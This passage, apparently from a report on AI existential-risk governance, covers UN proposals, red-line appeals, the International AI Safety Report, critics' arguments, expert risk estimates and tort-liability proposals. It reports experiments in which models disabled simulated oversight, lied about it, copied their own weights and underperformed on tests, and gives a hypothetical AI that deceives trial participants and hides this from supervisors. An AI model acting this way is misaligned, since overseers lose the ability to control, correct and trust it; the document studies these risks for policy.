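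- a special session of the General Assembly on artificial general intelligence
- a global observatory to track progress and give early warning
- an international system for certifying that such systems are secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention, meaning a treaty that later protocols fill in
- a study of whether to create a UN agency for the technology

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the Assembly. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it, and more than 200 prominent people signed at the launch. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no country would permit, with strong enforcement. The appeal left governments to choose the lines, though its organisers offered examples, such as AI systems copying themselves without human approval or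 controlling nuclear weapons. The dangers it mentions include engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights abuses, which gave people who doubted the extinction argument a reason to sign.

One month later the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Its supporters define superintelligence roughly as AI that outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. The statement lists human extinction among its concerns, after economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and control.

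Unlike the one-sentence statement of May 2023, this one proposes a specific remedy. The institute's pause letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, but this ban would end only with scientific consensus, which could take decades because experts disagree so widely about the danger. Since superintelligence does not exist yet, a regulator would need a sign that a project was heading towards it, such as the computing power it uses or its results on certain tests, and would have to stop the project before anybody knew whether it would have succeeded. Red lines on behaviour are easier to check, but only once a system is capable enough to cross them.

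Neither appeal had moved the summits by February 2026. The New Delhi declaration contains no red lines and no prohibition.

### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park did start one lasting project on the science, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The nominating countries include China but not the United States. Like the UN panel, the report makes no policy recommendations.

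The International AI Safety Report became narrower in scope while the summits' agenda broadened. The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second mostly leaves these topics to others, including the UN panel, and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The 2026 report counts a case as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing or power grids. The report concluded from evidence up to December 2025 that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas.

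Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it was told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible under conditions designed to bring it out, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. The models also usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

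Other experiments made test results weaker evidence that a model is safe. Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Leading models also regularly recognised when they were being tested. In 2023, Bengio and Hinton's group had called feigned obedience mostly theoretical, but by the end of 2025 researchers had produced versions of it in the laboratory.

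Bengio and colleagues do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They attribute the dispute to different expectations about AI's capabilities, behaviour and deployment. In a hypothetical example, two reasonable people estimate the probabilities of the required capabilities, behaviour and deployment, each assuming the ones before it. The first says 80%, 50% and 50%, which gives a 20% chance of losing control. The second says 20%, 10% and 10%, which gives 0.2%. Their results differ by a factor of 100, though they differ by no more than a factor of five on any single condition.

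Separating the conditions also helps in choosing a policy. Tests for self-copying address ability, research on training methods addresses tendency, and limits on access address opportunity. The second person may still support keeping AI agents out of power grids, because that also prevents ordinary accidents, but is less likely to support a ban on superintelligence.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. The argument that existential harm is irreversible favours acting early.

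### The nuclear and climate models

Proposals for an international AI body usually follow one of two models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Altman cited as a precedent at the Senate hearing, checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research but has no power to limit emissions.

A nuclear-style agency would address competition between countries by letting each government check that the others were restraining their developers. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that use enough electricity to be noticeable, so inspectors might track chips much as they track uranium. Unlike a scientific panel, the agency could then verify compliance with a licensing rule or a ban.

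The nuclear comparison works less well once training is over. A finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and better methods may let the next developer reach the same level with fewer chips. Inspectors know how far a state must enrich uranium to make a bomb, but Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to decide what level of danger from AI should make safeguards mandatory. The IAEA was also founded in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, whereas an agency meant to prevent extinction would have to exist before the disaster.

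An AI version of the IPCC would require much less of governments, and it suits a time when experts disagree. But the IPCC model is slow. Governments approve its summaries by consensus, and a full round of assessment takes several years. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a faster arrangement. A council of 40 states would approve an annual report, could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds majority, and could otherwise record dissent in footnotes. They thought governments would take a report more seriously if they helped produce it. The General Assembly opted for a panel of 40 experts without such a council, which protects the text from government editing but may make it easier to ignore.

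Morse and colleagues also wanted a working group to define risk, explicitly including loss of control, and to propose thresholds. The group would have revived the task the ministers set themselves in Seoul. The other three proposed groups would have covered social and economic impacts, access to AI, and development.

### The priorities of most member states

That balance reflects what UN members had already agreed. Morse and colleagues found three goals shared by the Compact and two Assembly resolutions of 2024. Two are about development: closing the divide between countries that have AI and those that don't, and using AI for the UN's development goals. The third is making AI safe, secure and trustworthy.

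The objection to putting extinction first is that most member states have more pressing problems with AI. Bengio and colleagues report that over half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with fewer than one in ten in many poorer economies. They also cite an estimate that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. The government of a low-income country has good reason to fear being left out. It also hosts no frontier developer, so it can do very little by itself to reduce the risk of extinction, and it may save more lives in expectation by working on AI for clinics or farming. It may also suspect that safety rules written by rich countries will keep the best technology in those countries.

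This seems largely right about national budgets, but it is a weaker reason to leave extinction off the UN's agenda, because a country without AI companies would not escape a catastrophe that started elsewhere. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, made a similar point on a New Delhi panel that Digital Watch recorded in *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). She said Singapore builds no aircraft but has to care how others build and maintain them, because millions of people pass through its airport. On the same panel, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, wanted more attention to job anxiety, manipulation and the strain on democracy, which can do damage without a catastrophe.

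The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests a way to combine wider access to AI with inspections. Its founders offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology together with safeguards against military use. An AI agency could offer poorer countries computing power and models in return for supporting inspections, though most inspections would be in the United States and China, and both governments would have to agree. The New Delhi declaration includes several schemes for wider access, but all are voluntary and none is tied to inspections.

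## Critics of the framing and the evidence on their claims, 2023 to 2026

Within days of the pause letter, researchers whose work its signatories had cited complained that extinction was the wrong priority, before poorer countries made the same complaint. One was Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 critique of large language models. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter promoted priorities that benefit the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, and that ignoring present harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Since then, critics have argued that the framing distracts from present harms, relies on made-up probabilities, serves large AI companies and misunderstands the technology.

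### Distraction from present harms

On 31 March 2023, Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major replied to the letter in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of its requests, such as watermarks that distinguish real from synthetic media. But they thought talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulation that makes developers disclose their training data and model architectures and holds them responsible for what their products put out. A legislator could support such regulation without taking a position on whether AI might end humanity.

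*Nature*'s editors made a similar case in June 2023 under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Scientific American*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee, while not ruling out catastrophe, called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. Members of the UN's scientific panel also warned against apocalyptic language in 2026.

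In Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla asked the US government's new AI Safety Institute to cover the full range of algorithmic harms, so that newer concerns would not overshadow them.

These critics all make a causal claim, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of it into two steps: the warnings increase hype and investment in AI, and the hype then distracts people from current harms. The first step may mistake correlation for causation, because the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings. A simpler version, without the hype, is that attention is limited, so a person who worries more about extinction will worry less about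 bias.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the simpler version of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

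The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. If such headlines distract people from immediate risks, the ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table shows the results for those ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the P values are adjusted for multiple testing. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

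| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only the first is significant. In Study 2, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, a drop that narrowly missed significance. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and did not find the drop. Its estimate and unadjusted P value (0.45) imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as the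 drop in Study 2.

A few headlines about extinction probably don't make ordinary readers care much less about bias or job losses. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. That conclusion is too strong, because participants read only five headlines, not years of coverage, and could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. Legislatures do have to choose, because their time is limited. A committee that spends six of its ten hearing days on extinction has four left for everything else, even if every member would rate both problems nine out of ten.

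*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings affect agenda-setting and funding. Settling the institutional question would require comparing hearing time, staff, grants and enforcement before and after the warnings, and estimating what would have happened without them.

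Extinction did not crowd out other topics at the 2023 Senate hearing or the later summits, but the International AI Safety Report had less on present harms in its second edition than in its first.

Whether the two causes compete also depends on the law. Requiring a licence to train the largest models does not help someone whom a small facial-recognition program has wrongly identified to the police. Incident reporting and outside audits can help with both causes. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that regulators have to deal with short-term and long-term risks anyway, and that separate communities of specialists would waste limited money. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that solving current problems could help to prevent extinction.

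In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, even campaigners whose main worry is extinction may win more public support for laws to prevent it by talking about those subjects instead.

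### Probabilities without a track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no estimate of the risk is good enough to justify restricting people's freedom, because a government owes its citizens reasons and a guess does not count as one. They do not claim that the risk is zero.

Some critics see three ways to defend a probability of existential risk from AI. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. But no machines have ever taken over from their makers, and comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are too loose to yield a number. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with thousands of observed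 small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, which they argue deserves trust only if the forecaster has a good record.

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of it happening by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions such as geopolitics, gave a median of 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

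A good record on ordinary questions can't show whose estimate of extinction risk is right. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly. The other never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. Such events almost never happen, so her exaggeration hardly affects her score. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she is the worse forecaster under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore overstate the chance of extinction by a factor of 10,000 and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that real estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it.

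Price replies that officials can't avoid rough probabilities, since leaving AI alone is also a decision. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks the burden of proof should depend on how bad a mistake would be, so people should take worse disasters seriously at lower probabilities. He suggests the standard of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk from species-threatening AI.

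The two sides disagree mainly about the burden of proof, which Narayanan and Kapoor put on anyone who wants to restrict AI and Price puts on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger. Price's principle is a good reason to investigate the warnings, but it doesn't establish which law to pass, and a bad law can also do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about whether a restriction would raise or lower it.

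A tax on expected harm and Bostrom's expected-value argument both require an estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe. If-then commitments mostly do not, so they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that are worth having even if the risk is negligible.

### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to get more careful estimates with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts gave probabilities only for risks within their expertise, so each of the 24 risks received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over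 the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new precautions and once assuming "pragmatic" ones that governments and organisations would find cost-effective.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions. It rated dangerous capabilities highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and power centralisation at 18.0%. With pragmatic precautions, these estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 11%. The estimate for AI misalignment, meaning systems that pursue the wrong goals, fell by 8 points to 9%, and no risk fell below 5%.

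These 24 figures measure something different from the tournament's, and none is an estimate of extinction risk, so they are less alarming than the comparison makes them look. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage such as a global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others. At the US government's approximate figure of $13 million a life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths. A wave of cybercrime could cost that much without threatening anyone's survival. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks already do more damage than that every year.

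Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several likely biases. Their experts specialise in AI risk and may have no record as forecasters. Some volunteered, and all rated the areas they knew best, where they may be unusually worried. Most of the panel (79%) came from Europe or North America. Earlier research found that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe more strictly (as 800 million deaths in one case) produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel also did not say which precautions would work, and each member may have imagined a different set.

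The Delphi study doesn't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because it relies on the same kind of judgment and is subject to some of the selection effects they describe. Its estimates do have a deadline of 2030, so people will be able to check some of them. The rankings may also be more useful than the percentages, because an expert who is gloomy about everything raises all the percentages without changing the order. When all the experts named their three main worries, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 22.1% disinformation. No danger dominated, and the list includes concerns from both camps.

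### Who gains from the warnings

Some critics think extinction warnings help to concentrate power. The *Nature* editorial, as Price quotes it, compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Nature*'s editors expected too little regulation, whereas Senator Hawley worried at the 2023 hearing about regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it regulates. Both could be right if large firms prefer rules about future systems to rules about the products they sell now.

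Much of the evidence about motives concerns money. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. The pause would have held back OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded and left on poor terms. DAIR's statement also cast suspicion on academics, many of whom depend on Silicon Valley for money.

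Critics also point to the conduct of AI executives. According to *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), executives who believed that their current or next systems might kill everybody should have shut down their data centres at once. An executive could answer that shutting down alone would leave the field to less careful rivals. That answer also suits the executive's interests, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether it is sincere.

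DAIR's statement attacked longtermism, roughly the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, and associated the Future of Life Institute with hopes for enhanced "posthumans", space colonies and trillions of digital people. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the motive for the race to build artificial general intelligence to a family of movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym that begins with transhumanism and ends with longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse are part of the same project. They would rather have developers build systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test.

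This history may help explain why some researchers give so much weight to people who don't exist yet. It does not show that the danger is imaginary, and people who reject all of these movements can still object to the risk of being killed.

A rule's effects don't depend on its supporters' motives, so they need separate evidence. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion a year, but half for a start-up with $40 million. The licence protects the large firm from competition even if the person who wrote the rule had no financial interest in that firm. If the law exempts small models, as Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2023, the start-up may pay nothing, and the rule burdens mainly the large firm, even if that firm lobbied for it. Strict liability can favour small firms, because they are more likely to be judgment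 proof, meaning they lack the assets to pay the damages they owe.

Motives matter when a legislator has to rely on someone's word. A company's claim that only a few firms can be trusted with powerful AI is weak evidence, and when a company drafts a bill, legislators have good reason to look for clauses that help it. Saeri and colleagues also describe a kind of capture unrelated to extinction warnings, in which developers under competitive pressure push governments for weaker rules or offer self-regulation instead. A critic who alleges capture therefore needs to name the rule, the firms it favours, and what would happen without that rule.

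### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor went on to question the view of AI behind the warnings. They treat AI as a tool, in the same broad class as electricity and the internet, and not as a separate species that might become superintelligent. A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still change almost everything, as electricity did. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs.

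Critics such as Narayanan expect AI's effects to be slow. He distinguishes between AI methods, applications and adoption, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice for his talk, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A laboratory might find a better method in months, but somebody then has to turn it into a product, and organisations have to retrain staff, change their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. For example, a model that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist changes little until hospitals, insurers and courts have adjusted to it.

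If the effects take decades, society has time to respond, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy for catastrophic risks is resilience, or improving society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. This could mean faster software repairs and reliable backups to counter AI-assisted cyberattacks, and disease surveillance and spare vaccine-making capacity to counter engineered viruses. These measures also work against human hackers and natural epidemics. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI, and they warn that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

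Suppose a resilience programme costs $20 billion and prevents $30 billion of ordinary damage, while a ban costs $500 billion in lost benefits. The programme is worth having even if the risk of extinction is zero, but the ban is worth having only if that risk, and the ban's effect on it, are large enough. Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk or the ban's effect on it will choose the programme, while someone who is confident that the risk is 10% may want both.

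Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their argument and have since elaborated on it. The online edition of *AI as Normal Technology* has linked to a companion guide since September 2025, and they are expanding the essay into a book. In a set of slides on the World Bank's website, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan asks about preparedness for catastrophe and answers, "We have work to do but we're on track". He advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion, which means helping people and organisations adopt AI.

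In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but rejects their "normal technology" label, arguing that a gradual start does not mean AI resembles earlier technologies. The essay says their policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason: slowing down defensive capabilities would be especially dangerous because AI is *not* normal.

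Slow adoption also gives little protection against some forms of loss of control. A model could copy itself out of a laboratory during a test, before any hospital or insurer had adopted it. A defender of the normal-technology view could answer that the escaped model would still face firewalls, banks' security checks and human investigators, all of which resilience measures would strengthen. That is plausible for a system about as capable as a skilled criminal but less so for one that is far more capable, so the dispute depends on whether such systems are possible and how soon they could be built. Resilience also can only help before extinction, by keeping a survivable disaster from becoming one that nobody survives.

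None of this is an argument against suing AI companies. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, job losses or environmental damage. If AI is a normal technology, it would be odd to exempt it from the accident law that applies to cars and medicines.

### Harms that add up

Many people in both camps picture an AI catastrophe as a single overwhelming event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller AI harms weaken political and economic systems until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this account, manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and lost jobs are both present harms and steps towards an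 existential catastrophe.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. For example, disinformation might stop people from cooperating in a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues cite a related argument that people have power because economies and governments need their labour, thinking and consent, so they can strike, shop elsewhere or vote. If AI replaces what people contribute, those checks may weaken even if no machine attacks anyone. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than slow structural harms.

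If existential risk can come from thousands of ordinary systems, a licence for the largest training runs could miss it entirely. Privacy law, competition law and the transparency rules that Gebru and her co-authors wanted would then also count as protection against it.

Liability would handle the ordinary harms that firms cause individually better than a collapse they cause together. Suppose 100 firms each cause $10 million of harm that victims can prove, for a total of $1 billion. Together they also create a 1% chance of a collapse that would cost $1 trillion, which adds $10 billion in expected harm. Every firm can afford its $10 million, so the judgment-proof problem does not arise for the ordinary harms. But no victim can sue over a collapse before it happens, and afterwards no victim could show which firm caused it. The firms would therefore pay for $1 billion of the $11 billion in expected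 harm, or about 9%.

The weakness of the idea is that almost any harm weakens society a little, so a regulator who accepts it still has to find out which harms matter most. Societies also repair damage by passing laws, fixing software and retraining workers, and on Narayanan and Kapoor's view they will have decades to do it. Harms accumulate only if they happen faster than societies can repair them, and both rates are hard to measure. Some of the original critics may not want to connect the two camps' concerns in this way, because a man arrested over a facial-recognition error deserves a remedy whether or not his arrest brings civilisation closer to collapse.

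## Punitive damages for catastrophes that have not happened, 2024 to 2026

Many of the disasters that worry AI researchers would start with one system from one developer, whereas no victim could sue over a collapse that a hundred firms caused together. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, proposes two changes to US law for these single-developer disasters in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers would be strictly liable for a class of harms caused by advanced AI, and in near-miss cases courts would add punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe that did not happen.

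### Abnormally dangerous activities

US courts already impose strict liability on activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger injures a neighbour, its owner has to pay, however good the fence was. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and create a large risk even when people take reasonable care. Judges also consider its value to society, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

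Weil thinks that training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals fits this description. He wants strict liability because a plaintiff who alleges negligence has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, there may be no such precaution. Courts also seldom ask whether the defendant should have been doing the dangerous thing at all. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was necessary or a smaller car would have been enough.

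Two features of the doctrine weaken Weil's argument. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, points out that courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. This problem does not arise if a model escapes during the developer's own tests, because the developer has not sold anything. The second problem is that an activity in common use cannot qualify under the newest Restatement, an influential summary of US tort law. Only a few firms train frontier models today, but Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread. Weil told AXRP that judges could extend the doctrine to AI without a radical break, but that he did not expect them to.

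Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature could draw a sensible line if it declared certain AI capabilities abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify, but the answer is less clear for a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. He thinks the only reasonable way to decide is to weigh each capability's risks against its benefits, which courts already do more openly under negligence.

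### Charging for the risk

Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil wants courts to award damages before the catastrophe. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors. The participants become seriously ill and sue. The developer has learned, through relatively limited harm, that its system will deceive people to reach a goal. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

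Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives a numerical example. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each plaintiff receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

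His general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages is:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *S* is the punitive damages this plaintiff receives.
- *N* is the expected harm for which no court could collect compensation.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury.
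- *EA* is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion, *CP*/*CT* is one hundredth, and everyone suffered the same kind of injury, so *EP*/*EA* is 1. The result is $20 million.

Elasticity measures how closely an injury is connected to the possible catastrophe. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected harm would also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they would reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Suppose the system deceived only 50 of the participants, and the other 50 fell ill because it misread a table of doses. Teaching the system to read tables would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so the elasticity might be 1 for the deceived participants and 0.2 for the others, with an average of 0.6. The total would still be $2 billion, but each deceived participant would receive about $33 million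 and each of the others about $7 million.

Elasticity only affects how the plaintiffs share the charge. If all 100 injuries came from the misread table, *EP*/*EA* would again be 1, and the developer would owe the full $2 billion for a failure that barely resembles the catastrophe. The developer could still reduce the charge by making the catastrophe less likely, which lowers *N*, but a jury would have to estimate that risk from a case with very little evidence about it.

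The word "expected" in the definition of *CT* also makes a large difference. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, the expected compensable harm was $1 million, and each plaintiff should receive $200 million. The developer would then pay $20 billion one time in ten, an average of $2 billion, which matches the risk. Weil's example divides by the harm that actually occurred, which works only if the harm was certain. If the chance was 10%, the developer in his example would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

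A plaintiff who received $20 million for a $100,000 injury would get a windfall. Because the damages are meant to deter, it does not matter who receives them, and Weil suggests diverting part of the money to an AI safety fund.

### A ratio of 200 to 1

The punitive damages in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. With $10 million in compensation, a nine-to-one ratio would limit the punitive damages in Weil's example to $90 million, or 4.5% of the amount he wants. The table shows how the ratio depends on the risk that the jury finds.

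| Risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Expected harm | Punitive damages per plaintiff | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 to 1 |
| 0.02% | $200 million | $2 million | 20 to 1 |
| 0.009% | $90 million | $900,000 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.002% | $20 million | $200,000 | 2 to 1 |

The $2 billion charge would also fit under the limit if the trial had done about $222 million of harm. A ratio limit therefore restricts punitive damages most when a near miss does little harm.

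The Court did not make nine to one a rigid rule, and Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. He also thinks a statute would help, because the Court is partly concerned that defendants have fair notice of what they might owe.

Notice would not solve a second constitutional problem. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the lawsuit. Courts may consider potential harm, but the Court meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of Weil's $2 billion represents potential harm to other people. Even if the catastrophe were certain to kill the plaintiff, a 0.2% chance of losing a life valued at $13 million amounts to only $26,000 in expected harm. A legislature could call the charge a fee for creating risk instead of a punishment, but judges would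 have to decide whether the constitutional limit still applied.

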